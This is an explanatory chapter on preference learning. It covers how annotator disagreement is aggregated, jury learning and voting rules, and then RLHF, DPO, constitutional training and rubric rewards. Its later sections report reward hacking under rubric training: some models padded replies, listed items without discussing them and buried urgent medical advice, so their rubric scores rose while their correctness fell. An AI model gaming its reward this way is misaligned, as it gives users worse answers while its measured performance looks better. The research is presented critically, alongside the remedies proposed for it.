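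All of this assumes that everyone's choices reflect one shared scale, plus some randomness. People break this assumption when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. A might beat B on accuracy, B might beat C on clarity, and C might beat A on brevity.

Annotators can also have different preferences. If half of them prefer a short reply to a long one 90% of the time, and the other half only 10% of the time, the pooled figure is 50%. A model trained on the pooled answers then gives the two replies equal scores, although nearly everyone has a clear favourite.

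Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for this problem in about 89,000 decisive votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The votes covered 52 models and 116 languages. A single Bradley-Terry ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of the votes. Rankings fitted to one language or language family made much sharper predictions. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic.

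Some of Moondra and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. Roughly 70% of the decisive votes were cancelled out by opposite votes on the same two models. But the same share cancels when one model beats another 65% to 35%, which can happen even if everyone has the same slight preference. Arena also deliberately pairs models of similar strength, which makes close splits more likely. And they tested each ranking on the votes they had used to fit it, which makes rankings for languages with few votes look more accurate than they are. They report that five rankings together covered 96% of votes at a margin where the single ranking covered 21%. However, a vote counted as covered if any one of the five predicted it well, and by that standard even a ranking and its exact reverse can together cover a large share of votes. Language probably does matter, but these figures exaggerate how much.

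### When there is no single true answer

Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and adjudication all treat disagreement as error around one correct label, which suits questions of fact but not questions of value.

Suppose ten annotators judge whether replies are acceptable. Six accept replies that recommend doses, four reject them, and all ten agree about everything else. Majority vote labels the dose replies acceptable, but a developer who keeps the votes can still see the 60–40 split. Dawid-Skene estimates that the six are almost always right and that the four often reject acceptable replies, so its probability for "acceptable" approaches 100%. The more consistently the four reject dose replies, the higher their estimated error rate, and the less their rejections of other replies count. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that estimates of annotators' ability can be biased against people with valid minority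 views.

Test questions can remove such annotators even earlier, if a developer marks a disputed answer as correct and dismisses everyone who answers differently. An adjudicator settles the dispute by replacing ten people's values with one person's.

Research on aggregation has the same difficulty, because it needs correct labels to score the methods. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested their method on toxic comments, where it scored 79% against 72% for the weighted vote. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had called it toxic. The 79% therefore measures how well the method predicts the majority's opinion, and a method that correctly identified what a minority found offensive would have scored lower.

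## Keeping disagreement in the data instead of removing it

If six of ten annotators rate a reply that recommends a dose as acceptable and four do not, the merged label is "acceptable", the same as if all ten had agreed. The alternative is to keep every answer and decide later how to handle the split.

Keeping disagreement in the data is worth the trouble only if the disagreement contains information. In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank introduced the term human label variation for disagreement that comes from real differences of view or reading rather than from slips or misread instructions. Xu and colleagues, who include Plank, argue that such variation can improve a model because it shows which items people find contestable. They also think a dataset should represent people's differing values for their own sake. Experiments can test only the first of these arguments.

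Merging annotators' labels can also make a task look easier than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites classifiers for toxic comments that scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When researchers also counted the labels of people outside the majority, the score fell to 0.73.

### Soft labels and individual annotators

The soft label for a dose reply would keep the annotators' split, as 0.6 acceptable and 0.4 unacceptable. Suppose a model gives "acceptable" a probability of p. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is then

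−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 0.6. With the majority label the penalty is just −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a reply that divided the annotators. Training on all ten answers as separate examples has the same effect as using the soft label, because the average penalty is identical.

Soft labels need more than a few annotators per item. If a population splits 60–40, three randomly chosen people will all give the same answer 28% of the time, in which case the soft label will show no disagreement.

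A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements tests how well models can predict disagreement among annotators. The 2023 edition covered only subjective tasks, such as detecting misogyny and hate speech. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls training on merged labels "obviously inappropriate" for such tasks. In the 2025 edition, 15 teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025).

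In the paraphrase data, four annotators rated from −5 to 5 how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" mean the same thing. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, which is more than two points from any of their ratings. Teams could predict the soft label, which gives each of those four ratings a share of 0.25, or predict what each annotator had answered. For soft labels on rating scales, the organisers measured how far the predicted shares would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. Predicting a 4 when everyone answered 5 therefore gives a much smaller error than predicting a −5.

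Several teams first predicted each annotator's answers and then combined the predictions into a soft label. One team put as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible into a language model's prompt, and another used ten. A team that gave its model annotators' personal details found that nationality and ethnicity helped most, but warned against relying on them. The team that ranked first on soft labels for irony entered only that part of the competition, so predicting individual answers was not always necessary. The organisers compared entries with deliberately simple baselines, such as always predicting the most common answer, so beating them was not a demanding test. The competitions also measure only how well a model predicts disagreement, not whether users benefit from the predictions.

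### Choosing whose simulated votes count

A soft label shows how many people objected to a comment, but not who they were. If the four in ten who call a comment toxic belong to the group it insults, a moderator may want to give their view more weight. Jury learning, the method that Gordon and colleagues developed, lets the developer decide whose votes count:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate any comment, much as a film site predicts each customer's ratings.
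2. The developer sets the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
3. The system randomly picks annotators who fit, predicts their ratings of a new comment and averages them.
4. It repeats this with other annotators who fit and takes the median of the juries' averages.

A developer can vary the jury by comment, for example by reserving seats for religious people when a comment is about religion. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

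Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxicity. Compared with the dataset's annotators, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using the juries changed 14% of the classifications. A model that predicted each juror's rating was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone.

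The trial shows that the choice of jury changes decisions, but not that it improves them. The jurors were simulated, and an average error of 0.62 points could change the decision on a comment near the threshold. A developer who wants a particular result could choose a jury that produces it, although a written list of jury seats is easier to criticise than a majority vote among whoever happened to label the data.

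### What standard preference learning does with conflicting groups

Preference comparisons have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose 51% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
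| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 0.745 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.245 |

Response A beats each rival head to head, but response B has the highest average win rate. A reward model that gives each response a single score and is fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks B first.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens in general. When annotators differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture, the usual Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. This is because the fit matches expected wins to actual wins. In this example, the fit scores B about 0.71 above A, which implies that people prefer B to A 67% of the time, when they actually do so 49% of the time.

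The result changes if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training. The labels then record that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, so A comes first. This is a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that many developers take majorities first. These developers may think they are only cleaning the data.

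It is not obvious which response should win. B looks like a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, while 49% of people rank A last. But suppose A recommends a dose, B refers the user to a pharmacist, and C is a clumsier version of B. The real choice is then between a dose and a referral, and 51% want the dose. B wins only because the comparisons include C. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the model, B comes first whenever C makes up more than 2% of the responses.

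This weakness matters because language models often produce near-copies. One remedy Halpern and colleagues describe is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but the developer then has to decide what counts as close.

Borda count also ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and mildly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Poorer students need that information badly, but each comparison still counts as one vote, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. No method that uses only comparisons can always identify the response with the highest average benefit.

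Collecting a little more from each annotator could help, because if everyone makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly split between strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can tell these populations apart under certain assumptions, and that response times may also indicate how strongly people feel. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong feelings is risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence.

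The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response any score. Real reward models calculate scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, a simple reward model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The proof shows only that such cases exist, so it is unclear how common they are in practice.

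### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of scores. In one version, each response has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the chance that people prefer A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both spreads are 1, people should prefer A 76% of the time. If both spreads are 3, the figure drops to 59%. When a response wins some comparisons easily and loses others that it should have won, training can explain this by widening its spread. Another version drops the bell curve and learns a probability for each of several fixed scores.

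They tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The data given to the reward models did not show which half a comparison came from. The researchers then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the models scored the harmful response higher.

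| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, both, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, both, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
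| Fixed scores, both, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking responses by a pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of the learned distribution. When the researchers used average scores instead, the two models that learned a distribution did worse than the ordinary one. In a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A helpful but harmful response with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 therefore scores about −1.7, below a safe refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores about −0.2.

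This kind of caution suits jailbreaks better than questions of value. A bell curve is symmetrical, so a response that a few people love looks as risky as one that a few people hate. The Pell Grant information might therefore lose again. The disagreement in this experiment also came from two sets of instructions, and differences between people who follow the same instructions may be harder to detect.

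### Choosing a voting rule on purpose

If training already applies a voting rule, developers could choose that rule deliberately. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In one of its schemes, a panel ranks the responses to each prompt, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how each kind of person would rate a response, and the developer combines the predictions for a simulated sample of the whole population. A chatbot could also use a simulated vote to choose among candidate responses to each question.

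The difficulty is that reasonable rules disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

C wins under Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers them. B wins under ranked pairs, which gives priority to the largest head-to-head victories. The majorities also form a cycle, since A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8.

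No rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. In the 1950s the economist Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that a fair rule should meet. It should work for any set of individual rankings, produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, and rank two options using only people's preferences between those two. With three or more options, the only rule that meets all these conditions is to copy one person's ranking every time. In practice, most researchers relax the last condition and let other options affect how two options are ranked.

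Another approach is to choose responses at random, with set probabilities. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. For the 23 voters, it picks B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. When one response beats all the others, as A does in the 51–49 example, the lottery always picks it. This variety might be welcome for wedding toasts, but a patient who asks the same question about ibuprofen twice shouldn't get different advice by chance.

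Annotators could also manipulate the rule. In the 51–49 example, the 51% can make A win under Borda count by pretending to rank B last. B's average win rate then falls to 0.49, while A's stays at 0.51. Ratings have a similar weakness. Conitzer and colleagues imagine someone who thinks a response deserves a 3 when two others give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4. The median would be 6 either way. Paid annotators who see scattered pairs have little chance to do this, though an organised group rating a public chatbot might have more.

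### What happens to trained models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of keeping disagreement in the data. Its 1,095 participants, almost all living in the United States or Germany, rated responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and they differed in 85% of cases, though some of these differences may be as small as the one between "agree" and "strongly agree".

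Groups differed on some of the qualities. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. The regression tables in the extended version (2025) show that these percentages are differences in odds. If half of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 28% higher odds for sensitivity. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those under 31 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness. The two countries did not differ significantly on any quality. Of 70 comparisons, 7 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, but several of the differences were too strong to be plausibly due to chance.

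The researchers then trained seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as present or absent. The choice of raters had real but small effects on both measures. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

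The way the researchers handled disagreement made a much bigger difference:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement among raters is informative and that majority vote suppresses minority perspectives.

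The safest reading of the table is the narrower one that developers should use all the ratings they pay for. Whether they also need to preserve disagreement remains open, because averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one number per response. Majority vote did little better than using one person's rating. This is unsurprising, because three people using a five-point scale will often give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Keeping only the responses with unanimous ratings discarded about six-sevenths of them, so the model trained on the rest had far less data.

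Lower toxicity is also a strange measure of whether a model respects different views, because GPT-4o-mini scored every response using one definition of toxicity. A model could score well and still produce responses that a particular group finds offensive. Having people from each group judge the trained models would be a better test.

Training on five-point ratings also reduced toxicity 22% more than training on the same ratings merged into "agree" and "disagree", though the two-way version left out neutral ratings and so had less data. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, worked much better than a method that rewards each response according to its rating. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159 and the other method reduced it by 0.020.

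### Objections to keeping disagreement

Some disagreement is error, and a soft label preserves it. If four in ten laypeople wrongly believe that ibuprofen is safe with an anticoagulant, a model trained on their soft label will learn to give the wrong answer a 40% probability. For questions of fact, developers should still find and use the right answer. They can do this while keeping the individual answers, which make errors easier to find because a developer can ask the minority why they disagreed. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's preferences for similar reasons.

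Another fair objection is that some views should not count equally. A pharmacist knows more than a layperson about drug interactions, and a person who thinks harassment is funny is a poor guide to moderating it. Conitzer and colleagues treat equal weight as an open question, since some annotators are more experienced and others merely repeat what they have heard. But recording a view doesn't commit anyone to acting on it, and majority vote also gives some views no weight. Deciding who sets the weights is harder. Jury learning leaves this to the developer, and social choice theory can show what follows from a choice of voters but not who should get a vote.

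People's demographic groups are often poor predictors of their judgements. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, so knowing that a rater is a conservative or a woman reveals little about how she will judge a given response. Gordon and colleagues model individuals for this reason, although developers using their method still select those individuals by group. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to avoid groups by training a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed split. The Spanish ANNOTATE project instead gathers more information about each annotator, recording eye movements, heart rate and brain activity along with labels. This may improve predictions, but it is a heavy burden on people labelling social media posts.

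A product often has to give one answer. A filter, for example, either blocks a message or lets it through. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but also publishes the dissenting judges' opinions. A chatbot can sometimes do better by listing several common answers, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, or by adapting to the user. However, Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting can reinforce what people already believe.

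Even when a system must give a single answer, the split among annotators can help a developer choose it. A forum for abuse survivors might hide any comment that at least 20% of annotators find threatening, while a forum for political debate might hide only those that at least 60% do. Both forums could use the same soft labels, but a dataset of majority votes would fix the threshold at 50% for everyone.

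## Training models on human preferences, principles and rubrics

Annotators' judgements change a chatbot only when developers train it on them. In RLHF, annotators judge thousands of individual replies. In newer methods, people provide general standards, such as a list of principles or a rubric, and an AI system applies them to each reply. This takes far less human time, but people see fewer replies and so have fewer chances to notice problems nobody anticipated.

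### RLHF step by step

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. The training went as follows:

1. Contractors wrote example replies to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
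2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst.
3. A reward model learned to give higher scores to the replies that contractors had ranked higher.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote replies to about 31,000 customer prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's training penalty, or loss, is

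loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_w is the score of the reply that contractors preferred and r_l is the score of the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, since σ(r_w − r_l) is the predicted chance that people choose the preferred reply over the other. Suppose the reward model scores a referral to a pharmacist 2 points above a reply that recommends ibuprofen. The loss is 0.13 if the contractors also preferred the referral, but 2.13 if they preferred the ibuprofen reply, in which case training changes the scores much more.

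In the last step, the algorithm maximises the average of

r(reply) − β ln(π(reply) / π₀(reply)),

where π is the probability that the current model writes the reply and π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The second term penalises drift. If β is 0.1 and the model has become 100 times as likely to write a certain reply, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points. Without it, the model could drift towards unusual replies that the reward model has never seen and may score highly for bad reasons. The penalty also helps to keep the replies varied.

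### Skipping the separate reward model

RLHF is complicated to run because the chatbot has to keep writing new replies during training while a second model scores them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

It relies on a mathematical fact about the objective above. For any reward r, the best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to

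π₀(reply) × e^(r/β).

This can be solved for r, which gives

r = β ln(π(reply) / π₀(reply)) + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt. The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β ln(π(l) / π₀(l))).

Every term is now a probability that can be calculated from the chatbot or its starting version. At the start of training the two versions are identical, so the predicted chance that people prefer the winner is 50%. If β is 0.1 and training makes the pharmacist referral ten times as likely and the ibuprofen reply a tenth as likely, the predicted chance rises to 61%.

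Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it did as well as RLHF or better. DPO uses less computing than RLHF, but it does not make the comparisons more informative. It also assumes one shared scale of quality, so, like an ordinary reward model, it has trouble when annotators want different things.

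### InstructGPT and what has changed since

InstructGPT is now mainly of historical interest, but its results show why the method spread. Contractors preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%), but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

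These figures come from about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second group, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This suggests the model had not just learned the first group's quirks, although both groups came from the same vendors.

The researchers also told contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, even if a user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The training labels therefore reflected a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the trained model.

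Since then, AI systems have taken over much of the comparing. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI-generated preference data at equal dollar budgets, whereas earlier studies had mostly used equal numbers of comparisons. AI-generated data produced high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at budgets about 100 times larger, and never matched it on summarising. The quality of the human data also mattered, since one widely used dataset did much worse than another. These results are a strong argument against paying people for routine comparisons, but they don't show that an AI system could replace an expert such as a pharmacist.

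Developers now often don't need human opinions for mathematics and coding, because a program can check the answer or run the code. Written standards have become important for tasks such as giving advice about medicines, which a program can't check in this way.

### From verdicts to principles

Constitutional training replaces many human verdicts with a short list of principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. Anthropic's researchers started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which would explain how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. They prompted it to say what was harmful about such a reply and then to rewrite it. After several rounds with randomly chosen principles, they trained a model to imitate the final rewrites.

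That model then wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and an AI system chose the better reply in each pair according to a principle, so people did not label any replies for harm. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then continued as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. Some of the improvement may have come from better instructions to crowdworkers. Those who wrote the older labels had rewarded evasive replies, whereas those who judged the new models had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. A fairer test would compare the new method with training on human labels collected under the new instructions.

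A clearer benefit is that people can read the principles, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out what preferences they express overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution makes it much easier for the public to debate a model's values. But principles still need interpreting. To apply "Choose the less harmful reply" to a question about taking ibuprofen with anticoagulants, an AI system has to know that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Someone also has to choose the principles. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in "a fairly ad hoc" way and think a wider group should do it in future.

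### From principles to rubrics

Rubrics are more specific than principles because each one belongs to a single prompt. An AI grader checks a reply against every criterion, and the reward is usually

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a common mistake get 0.9. A rubric for the ibuprofen question could look like this:

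| Criterion | Weight | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Says to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Avoids recommending a dose of ibuprofen | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| Says that other painkillers may be safer | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding to watch for | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
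| Total | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The short reply scores 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74, and the long one scores 3.0 / 3.9 = 0.77. Training pushes the model towards replies that score above average for the same prompt, so here it would favour the long reply, which recommends a dangerous dose. A third reply that met every criterion except the referral to a pharmacist would also score 0.74, the same as the short reply. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that adding up points often hides such differences.

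Experts write some rubrics, but language models often write the ones used for training, working from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two kinds of rubric on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. They trained small models on about 3,500 of the prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
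| AI grader's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI grader's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

In the three rubric runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This worked better than adding up points in most of the study's tests. Physicians' rubrics did no better than AI-written ones based on a good answer, so the most valuable human contribution may be the answer rather than the criteria. However, HealthBench also marks replies with rubrics, which favours models that learned from rubrics.

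### Rubrics compared with preferences

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes the most direct comparison in training. The researchers had a large model write a checklist for each of a set of real user requests. They sampled pairs of replies from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them against the checklists, and trained that model on the better and worse replies with direct preference optimisation. They then repeated the training using two leading preference reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, instead of checklists to choose the better reply.

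On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the original model scored 78.1. Training with checklists raised this to 84.1, compared with 83.5 for ArmoRM and 82.0 for Skywork. When the same large model graded replies without a checklist, the score fell to 76.1, so the checklist itself clearly helped. Checklists were also the only method that improved results on all five benchmarks in the study. The paper's title still overstates the result, because Skywork won by a large margin on AlpacaEval, a test of more general requests. Checklists suit tests of whether a reply meets stated requirements, but they are less obviously suited to judging the other qualities people want.

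In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers judged the quality of legal work much better by stating preferences than by applying rubrics. The researchers used different prompts to make Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers then scored some of the work against expert rubrics and compared other pieces in pairs. On average, the rankings from the comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.91, against 0.15 for the rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

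The gap was smaller for single judgements. A lawyer's preference matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores matched it 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. With about 50 comparisons per task, most of the errors cancelled out. The study trained no models on either kind of judgement, and its results depend on the prompts having produced better and worse work as intended. But it suggests that experienced people notice things that a list of criteria leaves out.

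### Meeting the rubric and missing the point

A model trained on a rubric can learn to score well in ways the rubric's writers did not intend. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* reports an early case in which models wrote an overview of the reply instead of the reply. The researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the reply address the request directly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a medical experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model. After training on rubrics, the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to check whether a reply made the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One required that the advice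 to seek care not be buried in a long reply.

The researchers also edited 300 of the untrained model's replies to see what the rubric rewarded. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training had made the replies four times as long, but cutting their length by 42% did not fix the problem.

Rubrics mostly reward responses for what they include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong AI grader, then had three other AI models compare its replies with the original model's. These judges preferred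 the trained model on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

One remedy is to group criteria and give a reply a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the first three criteria in the ibuprofen rubric form one group and the last two another. The short reply still scores 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74, but the long one drops to 1.0 / 3.9 = 0.26. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a version of this method raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and also improved coverage. The untrained model scored much higher, at 54.1, but its cautious replies left out much of what the detailed criteria required.

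*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a remedy: ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always works. Without dropout, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions peaked at 67.5 and then averaged 50.4 late in training. Dropping about half the criteria raised the late average to 57.4. Stopping at the peak would have preserved more quality, but a developer has to pay for regular checks by a stronger judge to know when the score has peaked.

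Preferences can also help fill gaps in rubrics. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of replies during training and turns their differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, use an overall preference signal to recover qualities missing from a rubric. Combining rubrics with preferences seems sensible, because criteria show why a reply scored badly and an overall preference can capture what the criteria miss.

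Rubric training does not always make models worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, AI judges that were not given a rubric preferred the rubric-trained models for writing and dialogue. Nearly all the evidence of harm comes from AI judges grading small models, so it would help to have physicians and patients compare the replies.

### Asking the public for principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 adults in the United States to help write the principles used to train a model. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the team removed duplicates, nonsense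 and requests that training could not meet, such as reporting crimes.

To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They then estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. One with 100% and 50% scores only 0.5, however large the first group is. This method partly answers the concern raised in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that collective constitutions amount to majority rule. However, it protects only the groups that the voting patterns reveal, and it tends to leave out the questions people disagree on most.

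The researchers set the cut-off only so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing replies, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts matched Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

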